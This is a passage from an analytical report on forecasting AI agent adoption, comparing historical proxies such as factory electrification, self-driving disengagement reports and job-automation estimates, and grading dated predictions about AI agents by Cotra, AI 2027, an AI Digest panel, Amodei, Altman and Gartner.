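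METR's time horizons resemble these cost series, since both track how good a technology is. The study supports extrapolating such trends over short periods with wide error bars, but it doesn't test whether falling costs predict how much people use a technology.

### Electric motors and the factory

The economic historian Paul David studied the long gap between the arrival of electric power and its effect on productivity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged only then.

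Much of the delay came from how factories used the motors. A steam engine drove a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and left everything else in place, which saved some fuel but didn't change how people worked. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and put up lighter single-storey buildings. These changes made little sense while the old building and equipment still had years of use left.

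Even an accurate count of electric motors would have been a poor guide to when output would rise. A firm that has an agent fill in the same forms for the same manager to sign is much like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft that drove its machines.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest earlier case to AI agents, because a person hands them a whole task and may or may not watch. They also had an official indicator of autonomy. From 2014, California required companies testing them on public roads to report every "disengagement", when the technology failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. Journalists used the reports to rank companies each year by miles driven per disengagement.

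| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 |
| Waymo, 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | 7,965 |
| Cruise, 2022 | 863,000 | 9 | 95,901 |

Waymo's score fell by nearly three quarters in 2021, but a few months later it began running cars in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. The fall probably reflected more testing on that city's difficult streets, so its score worsened even as it made progress. Cruise, owned by General Motors, scored far better in 2022. In October 2023, California suspended its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

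Companies could influence the figure without cheating. They chose the roads, and an empty suburban street produces fewer disengagements than a city centre. They also decided which takeovers had been necessary for safety. If drivers take over 100 times in a million miles and the company judges that 20 of those were necessary, it reports 50,000 miles per disengagement instead of 10,000. Google, where Waymo began, replayed takeovers in a simulator to judge what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened. The method is reasonable, but outsiders couldn't check the results. Ranking companies by this figure also gives them a reason to tell drivers to wait a little longer before intervening, which could make testing more dangerous.

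Coverage was also poor. Tesla reported about 12 miles of autonomous testing in California for 2019 because it classed the system its customers used every day as driver assistance. The reporting rule applied only to testing, so cars dropped out of the data once they entered commercial service. Providers' records of interactive sessions similarly omit agents that customers schedule to run unattended.

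Forecasts of driverless service came mostly from the companies themselves, and many were far too early.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Google's Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Public trials near Phoenix in 2017, with safety drivers; driverless rides open to the public there in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016: a driverless ride service in 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing its technology, closed in 2022 |
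| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within about two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 51,000 driverless rides a day in California in September 2026 |
| Tesla's Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the car |

Brin came closest because he predicted only that ordinary people could try the cars. The others predicted a date for large-scale service, which also required regulatory approval, fleets of vehicles and a way to handle rare situations that testing hadn't yet revealed.

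Driverless cars did arrive after these failures, so predictions that they never would were also wrong. Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October the company opened it to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, based on data that companies must give the state.

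That ride count measures delegation much better than disengagements do, since each ride is a trip that somebody chose to hand over. It is also better than total mileage, which overstates the service because Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. Agent hours overstate finished work in the same way. Mileage is still the right denominator for crash rates.

### The estimate that 47% of jobs were at risk

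Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of automation, defined as a probability above 70%. A group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. A statistical model fitted to those judgements then assigned a probability to each of 702 occupations, based on features such as how much persuasion, originality or manual dexterity the job needs.

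Frey and Osborne estimated that computers could technically take over nearly half of American jobs in an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". Many readers took this as a forecast that those jobs would soon disappear, but Frey and Osborne didn't estimate how many employers would find automation worthwhile or how many new jobs would appear. Their method also treated everyone in an occupation as the same. In 2016 Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked instead at the tasks individual workers reported doing, and put the American figure at 9%.

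Employment later grew in some occupations that the model rated likely to be automated and shrank in others. The model gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.3 million of them in 2012 and nearly 1.6 million in 2024, which is faster growth than in employment overall. Jobs for heavy truck drivers, rated at 79%, grew from about 1.7 million to 2.2 million. Bank teller jobs, rated at 98%, fell from roughly 550,000 to 350,000.

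Such measures may still help predict which jobs will grow more slowly. Georgieff and Milanez (2021), in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, used a related measure for 21 countries and found that between 2012 and 2019 employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. Other trends could explain part of that difference.

The ranking gave developers of software applications a 4% chance of automation, but coding is now the work people most often hand to AI agents. The experts had judged jobs by what was difficult for computers in 2013. Current measures of exposure, including those in studies of young workers' employment, could become outdated in the same way, and faster.

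### Which proxies came closest

| Proxy | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A brief spurt in internet traffic | Doubling every 100 days | Doubling about once a year |
| The latest year's solar installations | Roughly flat installations | Continued rapid growth |
| Past changes in a technology's cost | The trend continues, within wide limits | Mostly within those limits |
| Electric motors in factories | Large gains in output | Gains about four decades after the first power stations |
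| Miles per disengagement | A ranking of who was closest to driverless service | The top company of 2022 lost its permits |
| Experts' view of which jobs computers could do | Widespread job losses | Growth in some high-risk jobs, decline in others |

The cost forecasts did best because they predicted a series from its own past values. Odlyzko's traffic estimates would have worked for the same reason, since yearly doubling had been the usual rate for most of the 1990s. A forecaster who uses motor adoption to predict productivity, or technical feasibility to predict employment, must also know how long the steps in between will take, which none of these indicators measured.

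A forecast can still fail when it predicts a measure from that measure's own past. The 100-day claim used traffic to predict traffic, and it failed because it took the fastest two years as normal and because the people who could have corrected it had reasons not to. Farmer and Lafond's cost records came from many sources and covered long periods, so no single boom or interested company could determine the result. For agents, an accurate count of tokens might support a decent forecast of token use but help little in predicting how many tasks people will delegate.

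### Does software spread differently?

These comparisons are all imperfect, because farmers had to buy seed, factories had to move walls and Waymo has to buy cars, whereas an AI agent arrives as an update to software that a firm already has. Weekly users of OpenAI's Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Factories could not have adopted motors that quickly.

*The Emerging Digital Economy* made a similar argument about the internet, noting that radio had existed for 38 years before 50 million people listened to it, television for 13 and the personal computer for 16, while the internet needed only four. The comparison overstates how much faster the internet spread because it counts from when the network opened to the general public, decades after engineers first built it. The count for radio must start well before regular public broadcasting began around 1920. Fifty million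 people were also a smaller share of the population by the 1990s.

Odlyzko found that even once people were online, new internet products and services other than the web and browsers took about a decade to become widespread. They were also software and cost almost nothing to copy, so the slow part was presumably getting people and organisations to change what they did.

That suggests the objection holds for trying agents but is weaker for delegating work to them. An update can put an agent on every employee's computer overnight, but somebody still has to give it access to the records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and find out which jobs it does badly. The survey of executives in four countries already showed much more adoption than use.

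A better version of the objection is that an agent can do some of the reorganising itself. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it, but a coding agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's old database. Agents could shorten the delay a great deal if much of it comes from technical work like that, but better agents would help less if it comes from managers and regulators deciding what they are willing to stop checking. Dated records from firms that adopted agents at the same time could distinguish these causes by showing how long each firm spent connecting the agent and how long it then kept a person approving its work.

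## How forecasts about AI agents have scored

People began attaching dates to their predictions about AI agents only a few years ago, but some of those dates have passed. The predictions concern capability (what agents can do), use (how much people rely on agents or pay for them) or economic effect (what happens to jobs and output). Forecasts have been much more accurate for some of these than for others, so a single overall score would be misleading.

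### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a figure below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest time horizon, just under five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra explains that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she forecast a longer one because progress might have sped up recently.

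That essay came out on 5 March, only seven weeks after the forecast. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra now guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if that could be measured. She also suspected that very long tasks might not be much harder than long ones, since a month-long software project is often a bundle of smaller jobs. Agents that can do 80-hour tasks might therefore finish projects of almost any size by dividing them up. She doubted this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

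In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours. The verdict on both of Cotra's figures depends on which tasks count.

| Tasks that count | Result by November | January median (24 hours) | March guess (over 100 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, harder tasks with checkable answers | Up to 27 hours | Slightly too low | About four times too high |
| The older task set | No reliable figure above 16 hours | Probably too low | Impossible to score |

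The new tasks are the fairer test of Cotra's forecasts, because she wrote in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours, and that adding them would change the mix somewhat. Her first forecast was very good by that test, and she was wrong to abandon it.

The older set leads to a different conclusion. Cotra had described her 80th percentile as a horizon too long for METR to pin down, probably around 40 hours. On that reading, METR's May warning about horizons above 16 hours already put the result near the top of her range, and she was right in her March essay to call the forecast too low.

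The two task sets may also measure horizons on different scales. If the best horizon rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, it doubled about once every eight months, but METR's trend has horizons doubling every 3.6 months. It seems more likely that the February figure was too high, or that the new tasks give the same model a shorter horizon, than that progress slowed after February. METR's David Rein had called the February measurement "extremely noisy", as Understanding AI reported. If the new tasks halve a model's measured horizon, the best models would have reached about 54 hours on the old scale, well above Cotra's range.

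In a small poll, METR's staff gave only around a 60% chance that the question of the end-of-2026 time horizon would have a clear answer.

### Trend lines and betting markets

A forecaster with a ruler could have done about as well as Cotra, but only by choosing the right stretch of the trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of the paper that introduced time horizons, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of about 50 minutes. That model came out 21 months before November 2026. With a doubling time of $d$ months, the forecast is

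$$h = 50 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{21/d}$$

The long-run doubling time of seven months gives 6 hours 40 minutes, a quarter of the actual figure. METR had also noted, from only six data points, that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. Doubling every five months gives 15 hours, and every three months gives 107 hours. The actual figure fell within that range, but the range is too wide to be much help in planning a budget.

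Other forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls reasonably compelling arguments for progress so fast that horizons might have reached eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, as developers ran out of room to scale up reinforcement learning quickly. METR's November trend does not show a slowdown yet.

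Bettors on the play-money site Manifold did well. A copy of the market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* from about February shows a 90% chance that the horizon would exceed 20 hours. A second Manifold market gave less than a 10% chance to anything above 45 hours. Its rule accepts whatever METR measures and doesn't name a task set, so it avoids the dispute over Cotra's forecast.

### AI 2027

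*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same group, compares the scenario's dated figures for 2025 with what happened and concludes that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

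That percentage depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the reviewers averaged within each category first. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. The scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%, so scores rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. OpenAI's revenue had reached about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, more than the predicted $18 billion.

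Time horizons are harder to grade because of a mistake in the original chart, which did not match the model that was supposed to produce it. The AI Futures Project review puts progress at 66% of the pace on the chart, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the model. The lower figure is the fairer grade for the published forecast because readers could see only the chart. An early critic, commenting under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), pointed out that GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, while the chart showed four hours by the end of the year.

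The scenario also predicted that in 2025 agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find many users, while coding agents would begin to change programming. Both predictions held up well, but they were vague enough to be hard to prove wrong, and the people who wrote them also graded them.

Reviewers of the 2026 milestones disagree even more. Naam calculates that at 80% success the original scenario's horizons are 111 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues instead that progress is several months *ahead* of the scenario, because METR found AI progress at Anthropic running at about twice its earlier rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development.)

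Naam and Mowshowitz are grading different predictions. Naam's ratios concern the length of tasks that agents complete, and they have the same weaknesses as his other in-house comparisons. Mowshowitz is judging the speed of research. The scenario predicted that AI would multiply the pace of AI software research by 1.9 by the end of 2026, and METR's October findings at Anthropic imply about 1.7 from AI alone. That looks close to schedule, though the scenario's figure is about research and METR's is about test scores.

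A forecast can also score poorly because its starting estimate was wrong. The review marked research speed-up as behind pace in 2025, partly because METR's trial had since found that AI slowed experienced developers down. In a reply on the AI Futures Project blog (2026), an author explained that the group had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. The help may have grown roughly as predicted, but from a lower base.

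### Panels that forecast 2025

Individual forecasts attract attention when they are bold, so panels are a better guide to how accurate informed people's forecasts are in general. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict that year's AI progress. Epoch AI reports that most had some experience in AI but were fairly junior, and that half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives the median forecast for the end of 2025.

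| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixing | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with errors in both directions. The largest error was on Cybench. Forecasting published scores partly means predicting what companies will publish, and some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing Cybench scores that made their models look dangerous.

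Revenue was nearly double the forecast, partly because the survey's starting value was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, which was out of date. By December, the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same predicted growth to that base would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly half of the error in proportional terms. Respondents also underestimated growth, which was nearly fivefold.

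Cotra came third in the survey with the same pattern of mistakes. She overestimated most of the benchmarks and predicted about $17 billion in revenue. For December 2026, she forecast combined annualized revenue of $110 billion for the three companies, with $60 billion as her 20th percentile. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone is equivalent to $68 billion a year.

How accurately a panel forecasts depends a great deal on who is on it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. AI Digest's respondents, who expected fast progress, did much better on a similar kind of question.

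The institute now also surveys a standing panel of experts about adoption. In 2025 the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030. That forecast can't be scored for years, and the measure would include hours in which someone asked a chatbot for help but gave no work to an agent.

### Who reached 90% of code, and when

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted.

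The prediction was wrong for the software industry as a whole. The GitHub study estimated that 16% to 23% of projects had used a coding agent, which makes it implausible that AI wrote 90% of code in September 2025, even allowing for the AI-written code the study missed.

The prediction that AI would write 90% of code came true at Anthropic about a year late. Amodei maintained in October 2025 that it was already true at Anthropic and some of its customers, but the company still reported a share of 80% in June 2026. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) takes the figure in its title from the company's stock-market filing. The prediction that AI would write "essentially all" code by March 2026 was wrong even at Anthropic.

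Amodei's mistake was largely about who would follow. He seems to have expected everyone else to catch up with his own engineers within months.

### Agents that would "join the workforce"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents may "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The first half is true if a coding agent that takes assignments counts as part of the workforce. Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year by September 2025. The second half failed for most firms. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over three years. The prediction can't be refuted outright, because Altman said only that these things "may" happen.

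Most predictions about jobs cannot be scored yet. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was only 4.2% in June 2026, after the one-year mark, but the forecast runs until 2030. Some of AI Digest's respondents had expected job losses to make AI a major public worry by the end of 2025. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

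### Why Gartner's cancellation forecast is hard to score

Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. This forecast will be hard to check because nobody keeps a list of agent projects. Firms rarely announce that they have dropped one, and they may rename it or fold it into another. An auditor would also first have to decide which projects count, because of what Gartner itself called "agent washing", the relabeling of existing products such as chatbots as agents.

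Even with a complete list of projects, the answer would depend on which starting years are counted. Suppose firms start 100 projects in 2025 and another 300 in 2027. By the end of 2027, they have cancelled 50 of the first group and 45 of the second, since most of the newer projects haven't had time to fail. Gartner would be right if only the 2025 projects counted, because 50% of them were cancelled, but wrong if all 400 did, because the share would then be 24%.

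A high cancellation rate would also be a poor measure of how much work companies delegate to agents. A company that cancels three of its four agent trials and then gives the fourth agent all its customer email has a 75% cancellation rate, but it delegates far more work than before.

### The errors compared in months

These errors are in percentages, dollars and hours, but most can be compared by measuring how early or late the predicted value arrived. For example, if the three companies' revenue grew at a steady rate during 2025, it passed $16 billion around the end of July, five months before the forecast date.

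| Forecast | Kind | How far off |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra in January: 24-hour horizon by end of 2026 | Capability | About 2 months early, on the new tasks |
| Cotra in March: over 100 hours by end of 2026 | Capability | About 5 months late, if the November trend continues |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Capability | More than 6 months late |
| AI Digest panel: $16 billion in revenue by end of 2025 | Use | 5 months early |
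| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Use | A year late at Anthropic, later elsewhere |
| Altman: agents change companies' output in 2025 | Economic effect | Late for most firms |

Forecasts of what AI agents would be able to do were off by months, some too early and some too late. Forecasts of use underestimated how fast spending would grow, but changes in how people work came later than the heads of AI companies had predicted. This is probably because a few heavy users can raise spending quickly, whereas a prediction about "companies" or "code" in general comes true only if the typical firm changes. Forecasts of economic effects have so far been too early, though few have reached their deadlines.

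### How much a record this short can show

Famous predictions are a poor sample of forecasts because people remember the ones that were extreme, came from the head of a large company, or turned out spectacularly right or wrong. A forecaster's success can also be luck. If 421 people answered eight yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, one or two of them would probably get all eight right.

Grading every forecast from a source gives a fairer picture than listing famous successes. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, has graded all 69 it made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. But the report both chooses and grades its own predictions, and it's hard to say whether 48% is good without a probability for each one, since a forecaster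 could score 90% by making only safe predictions.

Longer-range claims can be graded only if they include intermediate steps. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Anthropic expects, at about 6%. It gives the company some credit for committing to a date, but says it would have been better to define the outcome more precisely and predict what would happen on the way.

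Cotra's record also shows how slowly evidence of a forecaster's skill builds up. She gave a 60% chance to a range of 15 to 40 hours, and the result was 27 hours. A forecaster whose ranges contained the answer only 40% of the time would often have succeeded too. Telling those two forecasters apart takes nearly 40 independent forecasts, if we accept a 5% risk of mistaking the worse one for the better and a 20% risk of failing to recognise the better one. Forecasts about AI agents are far from independent, because one advance in training can raise scores on every benchmark in the same year.

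The record is much too short to show that capability measures predict delegation. The panel for 2025 forecast most benchmarks closely but missed revenue by a factor of nearly two, so forecasting capabilities well didn't enable it to forecast spending, let alone delegated work. High scores don't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

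None of the forecasts graded here used benchmark scores to predict a measure of delegation, such as the share of insurance claims that AI agents close without human help.
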